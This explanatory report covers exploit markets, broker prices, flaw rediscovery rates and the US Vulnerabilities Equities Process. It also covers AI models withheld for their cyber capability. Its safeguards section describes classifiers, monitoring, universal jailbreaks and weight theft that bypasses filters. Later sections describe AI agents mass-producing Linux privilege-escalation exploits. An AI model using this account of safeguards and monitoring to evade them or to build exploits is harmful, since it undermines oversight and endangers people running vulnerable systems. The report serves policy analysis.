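# State demand for offensive cyber capability and the fate of withheld AI models

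## Secret software flaws and models kept from release

Almost all software contains flaws, some of which let outsiders break into the computers that run it. For decades governments have bought and collected these flaws, largely for espionage, and have kept many secret from the companies that could fix them. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and use such flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic declined to put the model on general sale. OpenAI, its main American rival, has since restricted access to one of its own models.

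When a developer withholds a model because it judges the model's cyber capability too dangerous to release, the model attracts thieves as well as the agencies that buy software flaws. A state can force the developer to give it access, decide which other customers get access, use the model in secret, or steal it from a developer in another country. To understand who ends up using such a model, readers need some terms from computer security and AI.

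### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the designers meant to prevent, such as crashing the machine, reading its files or taking control of it. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw to gain access or control. A patch is the fix that the software's maker (the vendor, or for free software the maintainers) releases to remove the flaw. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists; the name refers to the number of days the vendor has had to work on one.

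OpenBSD, a free operating system with a reputation for tight security, often runs firewalls, the machines that guard the edge of a network. For 27 years its code contained an error that let anyone able to connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely. Mythos Preview found the error, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its programme for lending the model to defenders. Anthropic told the maintainers, who issued a patch. The flaw, until then a zero-day, became a known flaw that remained open only on machines whose owners had not installed the patch. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis from the national security law site Just Security, puts the usual lag between a patch's release and its installation at weeks to months.

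A crash is of limited use to a spy, who wants to get in quietly and stay. In an example closer to what a spy needs, the same announcement says the model found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, and combined them so that an ordinary user could gain complete control of a machine. Historically, according to Just Security, attackers have exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities. Turning a flaw into an exploit takes human experts a lot of time, so Just Security considers the model's skill at exploiting flaws more novel than its skill at finding them.

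If an intelligence agency had found the Linux flaws first, it could have told the maintainers, but their patch would also have protected the foreign ministries the agency wanted to spy on. Or it could have kept the flaws secret and broken into the ministries, leaving banks and hospitals at home, which run the same Linux, exposed to anyone else who found them. The agency would have had difficulty protecting only its own side, because a patch has to go out to many people and an attacker who obtains it can use it to find the flaw.

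The skill of finding flaws can likewise be used to fix software or to attack it. Anthropic, which did not set out to train a model for hacking, attributed the model's abilities to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. MeriTalk, a news site that covers US government technology, quoted the company's explanation that the improvements that make the model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them. A developer that wants to sell the model's ability to repair software while withholding its ability to attack it has to control who uses the model and what they ask it to do.

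### Weights, access and safeguards

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the program performs well. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, had 1.5 billion of them. Weights are stored in files that can be copied like any others. Anyone with a copy and sufficiently powerful computers can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge, and the developer cannot recall the copy. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers for a time before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a paper on release methods.

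With hosted access, the customer sends requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company and receives answers, but not the weights. Defenders used Mythos Preview this way, through Anthropic's own interface and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A developer who hosts a model can see the traffic and close one account or all of them at once.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day, it had received a US government directive that barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off all customers to be sure of complying. No customer had the model files, so Anthropic had none to recover.

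Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from serving harmful requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards around Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for signs of misuse. When one flags a request, such as one about hacking, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable, and the user is told about the switch. At launch this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, including some harmless ones. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days so that its staff can look for attacks spread over many requests.

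Users can sometimes get round a model's filters with a method called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak lets them work with the model as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for one in Fable 5, and they found none in over 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial trial. Anthropic thought that universal jailbreaks probably can't be prevented completely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough for its monitoring to catch.

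Theft, coercion and withdrawal affect different parts of this arrangement. A thief who copies the weights avoids the classifiers and logs, which run on the developer's servers, and is limited only by whatever caution training has built into the weights. Someone who obtains a customer's login can only use the model under that customer's safeguards until the developer notices. According to Just Security, at least one group gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. A government that pressures a developer might want an ordinary account, an account with the filters off, or the weights. If it runs the weights on its own machines, the company can no longer see how it uses the model. Withdrawal ends only hosted access, so the order of 12 June cut off every customer within hours but would not have affected a copy already stored in another country.

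### The government bodies involved

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence for the United States, partly by spying on foreign computer networks. It also protects US national security systems, the networks that carry classified and military information, so the same agency has reasons both to exploit a software flaw and to get it fixed. GCHQ, its British counterpart, has the same two roles and handles defence through its National Cyber Security Centre.

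The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is part of the US Department of Homeland Security. It helps civilian federal agencies and the operators of infrastructure such as power grids and water systems defend their networks, and it has no spying role.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, also tests AI models before release, under agreements with their developers. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, does similar work for the British government. It tested Mythos Preview independently and judged the model's cyber capabilities a "step up" from those of other leading systems.

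### From GPT-2 to Mythos 5.2

Developers were withholding models before any model could hack. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate the production of spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and cited that field's long debate over what to publish and when. It acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild the model, but said withholding the weights would initially limit how many could do so and give the field time for discussion.

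OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model after nine months. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which accompanied the full model. By then, a student at the Technical University of Munich had replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing it after discussions with researchers. A group at Brown University had published a similar model, in part to show that this was feasible.

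The record up to the end of 2019 supports the common view of GPT-2 as a false alarm where spam and fake news are concerned, but it provides less evidence about states. OpenAI looked for misuse mainly by monitoring public forums, where amateurs talk, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the work of skilled, well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers would be hard to observe. They also mentioned, in a single sentence, that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but they didn't say what those governments did with them.

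The danger was only a forecast in 2019, but by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the model had already found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available, and gave about 50 organisations access for defensive work. It also said it eventually aimed to sell models of the same class widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

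Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its existing partners. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) highlighted the speed of the change, from a model for which no existing safeguards were sufficient to a public version in under three months. Anthropic received the government's directive three days after the launch. It first restored Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic did not say how many organisations regained access, but Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a Semafor report that more than 100 institutions in the United States did, including large companies and government agencies. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company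 restored Fable 5 worldwide (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI took a similar approach on 5 November, when it introduced a model that finds exploitable vulnerabilities and develops fixes for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. The company first gave it to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could greatly aid cyberattacks in the wrong hands, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

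Four days later Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the pair of models it sells as of December 2026. The two are the same underlying model, as the company states in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and cost the same. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can buy it. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. The programme for security teams has had three levels of access since October.

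What developers withhold has changed since 2019, when OpenAI held back a model's weights and later published them. Anthropic has not published the weights of Fable or Mythos, but the general public already uses the same model as Mythos customers, with filters that block hacking. Anthropic now withholds use of the model without those filters. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5.2 would therefore give an ordinary subscriber much of what a Mythos customer has. Without a jailbreak, people need Anthropic's approval, which the company has extended to more users in consultation with the US government since at least June 2026.

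## How governments buy and stockpile exploits

A government that wants to get into a foreign ministry's computers can pay its own staff to find a flaw and write the exploit, or it can buy a finished exploit. Many governments do both. They buy mostly in what the trade calls the grey market, where sales are usually legal and nearly always secret. Software vendors run a white market, paying researchers who report flaws to them, and criminals buy on a black market.

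Up to 2014, software vendors paid less than $10,000 for a flaw on average, though they offered as much as $100,000 for some. Malicious buyers will almost always outbid the vendor, sometimes by a great deal, according to *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a Harvard study of how often separate people find the same flaw. Governments outbid vendors too, so a researcher who reports a valuable iPhone flaw to Apple usually gives up money.

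### From researcher to agency

Exploits are awkward to sell because the buyer can't tell whether one works without trying it, and a seller who hands it over for a trial has nothing left to withhold. The internal emails of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, leaked online in July 2015 and are still among the best evidence of how buyers and sellers deal with this problem.

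The buyer and the researcher first agree on which program the exploit must work against, and in which versions and configurations. They do this early because adding another version later may be impossible or not worth the effort. The researcher then delivers the exploit, and the buyer tests it against the agreed list. The buyer typically pays after the test, so the researcher has to trust the buyer to pay for an exploit it already has.

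In an exclusive sale, the researcher promises not to sell the flaw to anyone else or reveal it. Exclusivity matters because each additional user makes it more likely that a victim will notice an attack and that the vendor will learn of the flaw. The buyer has no good way to check whether the researcher keeps the promise.

Buyers protect themselves by paying in stages. Suppose an agency agrees to pay $300,000 for an exploit, with a third due when the exploit passes its tests, a third after three months and the rest after six. If the vendor patches the flaw in the fourth month, the agency stops paying and the researcher receives only $200,000. The researcher therefore carries part of the risk that somebody else will find the flaw, even if the agency exposes it through careless use.

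An exploit broker is a firm that buys exploits from researchers and resells them, mostly to governments. Brokers test the exploits, find customers, and keep the buyer's name from the researcher. Some sales involve more than one intermediary. Hacking Team's emails describe a deal with Ecuador's intelligence secretariat that went through two, and they also mention resellers that negotiated for the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration.

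A patch cuts an exploit's value sharply but seldom to zero, since many system owners install it late. Agencies therefore have reason to use a good exploit sparingly, since each use may expose it, but also to use it soon, since someone else may find the flaw first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* describes decisions about when to use an exploit as partly a calculation about the risk that someone else will find the flaw.

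### Brokers and their prices

Vupen, founded in Montpellier in 2004, employed its own researchers and sold their exploits to police forces and intelligence agencies. In 2012 its team broke into Google's Chrome browser at Pwn2Own, a public hacking contest, and declined to tell Google how. Documents released in September 2013 showed that the NSA subscribed to Vupen's exploit service. A year later the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that the BSI, which protects the German government's networks, was also a customer, so some of the demand came from defenders.

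Vupen's founders closed the company in 2015 and started Zerodium in the United States. Zerodium bought exploits from independent researchers and, unusually, published what it would pay. By 2016 its list ran from $5,000 for the least valuable exploits to $1.5 million for one that could take over an iPhone. In 2019 it offered $2.5 million for the Android equivalent, the first time it had valued Android above the iPhone. Its reported spending on exploits grew from $400,000–$600,000 a month in 2015 to $1–3 million a month in 2019. In January 2025 the firm replaced its website with a single page holding an encryption key, and it has since closed.

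Newer brokers have offered more. In a price list published in April 2024, Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit and up to $5 million for an Android one. Operation Zero, a Russian broker that says it sells only to Russian companies and government bodies, offered up to $20 million in 2023 for a complete set of exploits against iPhones or Android phones. In March 2025 it offered up to $4 million for exploits against the messaging app Telegram. Advanced Security Solutions, a newcomer in the Emirates, offered up to $20 million in August 2025 for a way into any smartphone by text message.

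An iPhone flaw could sell for up to $250,000 in 2012. In 2024, Crowdfense offered at least twenty times that. The increase fits the usual explanation that Apple and Google have made their phones much harder to break into, so an attacker now has to combine several flaws where one used to be enough.

These prices are advertised maximums, and some serve as publicity. Zerodium said in 2015 that it had paid $1 million for an iPhone exploit, and many people in the field doubted it. Agencies may also pay more than the listed prices. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Ablon and Bogart report that one research firm said it charged three to five times Zerodium's list prices. At that rate, an exploit listed at $1.5 million would sell for between $4.5 million and $7.5 million.

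Ablon and Bogart also found that labour explains little of the price. Once a researcher had a usable flaw, turning it into a working exploit took a median of 22 days. Buyers pay mainly for scarcity and for the access an exploit gives them, which becomes important when a machine can do the labour.

### Budgets and national supply

Governments rarely publish what they spend on exploits. The American intelligence budget for 2013, which the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked, set aside $25.1 million for the NSA to buy flaws covertly from private sellers. That would have bought a hundred iPhone exploits at the top 2012 price, or four or five at Crowdfense's prices. Total spending on offence is far larger. In July 2025, Congress passed a tax and spending law that gave the Defense Department $1 billion for offensive cyber operations over four years, with no set share for exploits.

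In a 2025 Atlantic Council study comparing the American and Chinese supply of exploits, Winnona DeSombre Bernsen argued that the United States buys inefficiently. Its agencies prefer large defence contractors and demand very high stealth and reliability, and middlemen add to the cost. The United States also depends heavily on researchers from abroad, while China has a much larger domestic supply of trained people and makes more use of small private firms.

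China also keeps more of what its researchers find. Since 2018 it has discouraged them from competing in foreign contests such as Pwn2Own, and since 2021 companies have had to report flaws to the government within two days. According to an American indictment from March 2025, a Shanghai contractor called i-Soon sold to at least 43 bureaus of China's security and police ministries and charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. In those sales the ministries paid for the stolen mail and left the choice of exploit to the contractor.

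Exploit sellers and states sometimes trade with their side's rivals. In February 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, which had bought exploits stolen from an American defence contractor. A government that buys on this market therefore can't assume that it is the only customer or that its suppliers' exploits will stay with friendly states.

### Nobody but us

An agency that wants its own country's computers to be safe may still leave a flaw open if it believes no enemy could exploit it. The NSA calls this belief NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Before leaving a flaw open on these grounds, its analysts ask whether an adversary would have the computing power, money and skill to exploit it.

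Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, explained the idea of NOBUS ("nobody but us") in 2013 using the example of a weakness in encryption that takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit. Hayden thought the agency had no legal or ethical duty to get such a weakness fixed, because hardly anyone else could use it. Other NOBUS advantages have come from geography and law, since much of the world's internet traffic crosses the territory of the United States and its closest allies, and American courts can compel American companies to hand over data.

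The reasoning is sound for Hayden's example but weak for a flaw that the agency bought, because somebody outside the agency has already found it with ordinary skill and equipment and may sell it again. Critics made this objection well before 2026, and a 2012 NSA memo had acknowledged that other countries were catching up. Some of the NSA tools leaked in 2016 and 2017 by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers were easy enough for an amateur to run.

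AI models further weaken the NOBUS judgment, because skill was one of the things that set the NSA apart. Anthropic reported that people without expertise could use Mythos Preview to find and exploit sophisticated flaws. In one case the model wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws. Many of the flaws it found were ten or twenty years old, so a decade without discovery is now weaker evidence that a flaw will go unnoticed next year. When a NOBUS judgment rests on skill, an agency now has to consider who else can run a comparable model.

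### How long a flaw stays secret

A stockpile is the set of undisclosed flaws and exploits that a government keeps for its own use. The danger of keeping one depends largely on its rediscovery rate, the share of its flaws that someone else finds independently in a given period. If the rate is low, the government can use a secret flaw to spy for years at little risk to its own citizens. Two studies from 2017 produced very different estimates of the rate.

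Ablon and Bogart had the more unusual data. An unnamed research group let them examine more than 200 zero-day exploits collected over 14 years, according to *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017) in FCW, a trade magazine on federal technology. The Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years* reports that the group was a company that sold to governments, and that some experts believed the US government's collection was about the same size. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the flaws had since become public and when.

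The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of a given stockpile within a year. Even after 14 years the figure was only 40 percent, the news site CyberScoop reported. If those numbers hold for the NSA, reviewers who weigh spying against defence in good faith would rarely vote to reveal a flaw, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*.

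One supplier's exploits may not be representative of the market. A browser specialist's exploits could easily expire faster than those of a firm that works on obscure equipment, because thousands of people examine browsers.

Herr and colleagues instead studied flaws that people had reported so they could be fixed. They collected more than 2,600 from the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They kept only flaws rated high or critical, except for those in OpenSSL. They then counted the flaws that two different parties had reported independently before the public learned of them.

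In Chrome, 195 of 1,798 flaws (10.8 percent) had been rediscovered, compared with 77 of 352 (21.9 percent) in Android. The overall rate was 12.7 percent. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. OpenSSL had only two duplicates among 57 flaws, but its record-keeping may partly explain this. Its records credit one group with finding Heartbleed, a notorious 2014 flaw, although press reports show that two groups had found it within days of each other.

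After the Harvard figures were published in July 2017, Herr and Schneier acknowledged two mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), a correction to those figures. Some of the apparent rediscoveries in the Chrome records were multiple reports from one person, and others were duplicates generated by Google's automatic testing system. The team rechecked the Chrome and Firefox records, and the October version, which is the source of the numbers above, has slightly lower rates for both.

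### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. A professional firm had chosen the flaws Ablon and Bogart studied, built exploits from them and sold those exploits to customers who wanted them to last. Many of the flaws Herr and colleagues studied came from people hunting for rewards in popular software, and some may not have been exploitable. More people find the easy flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that more than one person reported the same flaw in 16.9 percent of cases at its most serious level and 28.1 percent at the next level down.

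The studies also defined a match differently. The RAND figure covers flaws in the private collection that someone else later made public. The Harvard study counted flaws found by any two parties, including an outside researcher and Google's own testing system.

Both methods miss rediscoveries, including the ones that should worry a government most. If Russian intelligence finds a flaw that the NSA holds, it will use it and tell nobody, so the flaw will count as not rediscovered in either study. Herr and colleagues could also observe rediscovery only until the patch came out, because after that nobody has much reason to report the flaw again. However, some of their matches were probably not independent, since researchers watch each other's published work and look in the same places.

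For an agency's stockpile as it stood in 2017, RAND's rediscovery rate is the better starting point, because RAND studied flaws similar to those an agency would keep. The rate is probably too low, since it leaves out people who found a flaw and kept it secret. The Harvard rates are useful for flaws that many people are looking for with similar methods. Herr and colleagues would not apply their Harvard rates to the NSA's stockpile, and they removed a passage from the first version of their paper that had done so. They noted that someone else had already found one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers leak, but advised readers to treat the resulting 20 percent rate with scepticism.

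### What faster rediscovery would do to a stockpile

The annual rate can be turned into a survival curve. If others find a fraction *r* of the remaining secret flaws each year, the share still secret after *t* years is

(1 − *r*)^*t*

At RAND's 5.7 percent annual loss, about 75 percent of flaws remain secret after five years (0.943^5). Faster discovery raises the hazard, the underlying rate at which secret flaws become known at any moment. For a 5.7 percent annual loss, the hazard is −ln(0.943), or about 0.059 a year. If it were ten times higher, or 0.59, the share still secret would be about 56 percent after one year (*e*^(−0.59)) and about 5 percent after five (*e*^(−2.93)).

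The tenfold increase is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure for 2026. The table compares this assumed increase with the published rates, and extends the Harvard rates over several years as if they stayed constant.

| Rate of rediscovery | Still secret after 1 year | Still secret after 5 years | Time until half are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (Ablon and Bogart) | 94% | 75% | 11.8 years |
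| 10.8% a year (Herr and colleagues, Chrome) | 89% | 56% | 6.1 years |
| 21.9% a year (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 78% | 29% | 2.8 years |
| Ten times RAND's hazard (assumption) | 56% | 5% | 1.2 years |

The formula simplifies by assuming a constant rate of exposure. At 5.7 percent a year, 56 percent of a stockpile would be exposed in 14 years, but RAND found 40 percent, presumably because the easier flaws are found early and the rest are harder to find. An exploit may also stop working while its flaw is still secret, because vendors rewrite their code and sometimes remove the flaw unknowingly. If exploits last 6.9 years on average, only about half would still work after five.

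The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) cites Google's count of newly disclosed vulnerabilities, which rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The number that Google considers high-risk rose from 131 to 350, a factor of 2.7. If the rate at which stockpiled exploits are exposed had grown by the same factor, about 46 percent would remain secret after five years. This estimate is crude because the new disclosures may be in software that agencies don't care about.

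There is reason to expect the factor to grow. Herr and colleagues argued that when a tool for finding flaws is widely available, its users are more likely to find the same ones independently. They had in mind fuzzers, which feed junk data to software until it crashes. A capable model that thousands of defenders run against the same operating system would have a similar effect, and so would several models trained in similar ways. An agency whose model finds a flaw would have to assume that other people's models can find it too.

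An agency that wanted to keep 200 working exploits would have to replace about 12 a year at RAND's rediscovery rate and about 117 a year at ten times that rate, counting only losses to rediscovery. At $1 million each, a modest price for a phone exploit, the annual cost would rise from $12 million to $117 million, and few agencies could buy on that scale from brokers.

### A model produces many exploits

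An exploit gives its owner one way into one kind of system until the vendor patches the flaw. A model that finds flaws can also search the patched version and other programs for more. The clearest example is from November 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system of AI agents that uses the company's restricted cyber model to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, write exploits for them and propose patches.

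The agents first picked out security-relevant code that an ordinary user could reach. They listed 2,308 suspected flaws, tried to trigger each one in a sealed test environment, and confirmed 1,724 within 30 hours. They then tried to write exploits for the confirmed flaws. For 948, they produced one that let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine, and for 291 more, one that leaked information. Other agents drafted patches, and human researchers reviewed the results before reporting them to the kernel's maintainers. In June, OpenAI had reported 24 such takeover exploits from an earlier model.

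The run cost $1,213,430 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $1,280 for each takeover exploit. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives the same figure per exploit. In 2015, Zerodium would have spent the run's total cost on exploits in two or three months. The agents wrote a takeover exploit for 55 percent of the flaws they confirmed.

The $1,280 cost is not comparable to the $5 million that a broker offers for an iPhone exploit. All 948 exploits require an existing account on the machine, so a spy would first have to get in some other way. They worked on one common version of Linux in a test environment, but an agency would want them to work on a target's machine without being detected or crashing it. The $1,280 also excludes the cost of training the model, the engineers who built the system and the people who checked its output.

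Secrecy is also missing, and it is much of what a government pays for. OpenAI looked for the flaws to have them fixed. By 5 November, a third of them were being publicly discussed, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Exploits for those flaws would have had little resale value within weeks of the run.

A closer comparison is with a government's cost of making the same kind of exploit itself, and that gap is probably still very large. If an agency had to spend a hundred times OpenAI's figure to turn each result into a dependable tool, the 117 replacements a year in the tenfold case would cost about $15 million, less than the NSA's 2013 budget for buying flaws.

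### Whether demand falls or moves

Cheap discovery of software flaws could reduce the trade in exploits by shortening the time they stay usable. When a defender finds a flaw and the vendor patches it, every government that held the flaw loses it at the same time. If defenders keep running strong models on the most important software, they may remove flaws faster than programmers add them. There would then be fewer flaws to find, and a broker's customers would be buying exploits that might stop working before the last instalment was due.

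Scarcity raises the price of exploits. Phone exploits became more expensive over the past decade because phones became safer, and governments kept buying them. Governments want the information a target holds, and patching flaws doesn't reduce that demand. If AI models eliminate the easy flaws, the remaining ones will be worth more to anyone who wants to read a target's messages.

It seems more likely that part of the demand will shift from exploits to models that can write them. An agency with its own model could write exploits as operations required, so it would no longer need a large stock that loses value each month. It would also avoid dealing with researchers who might sell the same flaw to Moscow and brokers who know what it is buying. The main expense would be computing power. At list prices, the $1 billion that Congress approved in 2025 would pay for more than 800 runs on the scale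 of OpenAI's.

Brokers could also use models to find exploits to sell. This may suit governments of countries without a leading AI developer. They can't order an American company to give them access, and the company is unlikely to approve them as customers for an unfiltered model. They can still buy exploits, at prices that depend on how many sellers have a good model.

Published prices won't show such a shift quickly. Zerodium, which had the longest public record, has closed, and the other lists mostly cover phones, where attackers need rare combinations of flaws. The effect should appear first in ordinary server software of the kind OpenAI tested, where an agency that can use a strong model without its filters has little reason to pay a broker's price for an exploit.

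## How governments decide whether to reveal a flaw

After an agency buys or finds a secret flaw, somebody has to decide whether to tell the vendor. An agency that decides alone will tend to favour its own mission, which for a spy agency usually means keeping the flaw secret. An equities review is a government procedure that brings other agencies into the decision. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome, such as the Treasury's interest in keeping thieves out of banks.

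The US federal government decides whether to reveal a flaw through a review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP. Its rules were written when finding a serious flaw took skilled people weeks or months, and they apply only to flaws the government holds.

### How the VEP came about

In January 2008 President George W. Bush signed a classified directive on cybersecurity that told agencies to plan how their offensive skills could help defend American networks. A working group under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, drafted the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) during 2008 and 2009. The process took effect on 16 February 2010.

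For the next three years most agencies did not follow it. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, described this period to the news site Zero Day. *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the site's article, reports that the NSA reviewed the flaws it held internally, but its decisions did not reach the National Security Council, the White House body that was supposed to oversee them.

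The public learned of the process in April 2014 because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it to spy. ODNI denied this and supported its denial by revealing that the government had a formal review "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". *On VEP*, an essay published by Columbia University, gives the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, much of the credit for bringing out the details. The group requested the records and then sued for them. The government released a redacted copy of the 2010 rules in 2015 and a fuller one in 2016.

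Later in 2016 the Shadow Brokers began leaking NSA tools, and demands for openness grew. On 15 November 2017 the Trump administration published a new charter, which Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presents as a response to those demands. Under the charter, agencies should disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

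### How a flaw moves through the review

A flaw must enter the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. It counts as new if it was found since the original rules took effect in February 2010, and as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it or someone has published it. Badly configured devices and products designed without any security do not qualify. The agency that holds the flaw decides for itself whether the flaw meets these tests.

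The agency then sends the secretariat a description of the flaw, a list of the affected products, and a recommendation to disclose or withhold. The NSA, which has a large interest in using flaws, runs the secretariat, so it also forwards the submissions, keeps the records and prepares the annual report.

The secretariat notifies the other members within one business day. An agency with a stake in the flaw has five business days to say so and to accept or oppose the recommendation. If it objects, its experts and the submitting agency's experts meet within seven business days to seek agreement. If they don't reach it, the case goes to the Equities Review Board.

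The board meets monthly, or sooner if something is urgent. Its members come from the White House budget office, ODNI, the CIA and the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense. The Defense Department's delegation includes the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. No company has a seat, and nobody from outside the government represents the public.

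The charter lists the board's criteria in four groups:

- Defence: how widely people use the product, what access an attacker would need, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether a patch would appear and people would install it.
- Intelligence, law enforcement and operations: what the flaw offers against important targets, whether the agency has another way in, and whether disclosure would expose its sources or methods.
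- Commerce: how the government's relations with industry would suffer if its knowledge of the flaw came out.
- International partnerships: the same question for relations with other countries.

The charter assigns no weights to these considerations. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for judging the risk. Even Microsoft has trouble finding out which medical devices and cash machines contain its code.

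The board tries to reach consensus and otherwise votes. An agency can contest the result, which moves the case up to the National Security Council. If the decision is to disclose, the submitting agency should tell the vendor within seven business days where possible. The board can also choose a middle course by limiting how agencies use the flaw, or by giving selected organisations advice on protecting themselves without telling the vendor what is wrong.

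The board reconsiders a withheld flaw every year until the government discloses it or it becomes public or gets fixed some other way. If an agency discovers between reviews that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, the board has one business day to decide again.

In January 2020 the NSA announced that it had found a critical flaw in a Windows 10 encryption library and reported it to Microsoft. Loomis and Scott (2021) explain in *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains* that attackers could have used the flaw to read encrypted web traffic or pass off malware as Microsoft's own code. Almost every American company and agency ran the affected software or dealt with someone who did, so the defensive case for disclosure was unusually strong.

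### What the official numbers cover

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The other 9 percent included flaws that vendors had fixed before the NSA told them and flaws it kept secret for national security reasons.

The 91 percent figure doesn't show the number of flaws, their severity or how long the NSA had used them before telling anyone. Reuters reported soon afterwards, citing current and former officials, that the agency often exploited flaws first and disclosed them later. A flaw that the NSA used for four years before reporting it would still count towards the 91 percent, and the calculation omits flaws that never entered the review.

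The first official count of disclosures came almost a decade later. ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* puts the total at 39 for the 2023 fiscal year. Agencies had submitted 29 of these flaws for the first time, and the other ten came from earlier years, so the board had voted at least once to withhold each of those ten. ODNI did not say why the board changed its decisions. If it did so because agencies had seen other people exploiting the flaws, that would be rare direct evidence of how often others rediscover flaws in a government stockpile.

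ODNI did not publish the number of flaws withheld. If the old claim of 90 percent disclosure still held for new submissions, 29 disclosures would imply about 32 submissions and three flaws withheld, but nobody outside the government can check that claim.

Jason Healey, a cybersecurity researcher at Columbia University, told the Defcon hacking conference in 2016 that the NSA probably held dozens of exploitable flaws, which would fit a stockpile that grew by a few flaws a year. He had expected hundreds, but reached the lower estimate from interviews, budgets and public documents. Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016) reports that he had "moderate confidence" in it. Experts who likened the government's collection to Ablon and Bogart's put it at about 200 exploits. The estimates may differ partly because people count different things, since one flaw can yield several exploits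 and an agency can hold flaws that never go through the VEP.

### Exemptions and weak oversight

Agencies don't have to submit every flaw they hold for review. Paragraph 5.4 of the charter excludes flaws covered by agreements with companies or foreign governments that restrict disclosure, such as a non-disclosure agreement signed when buying a flaw or a memorandum of understanding with an ally. An agency must still report these flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many it has excluded.

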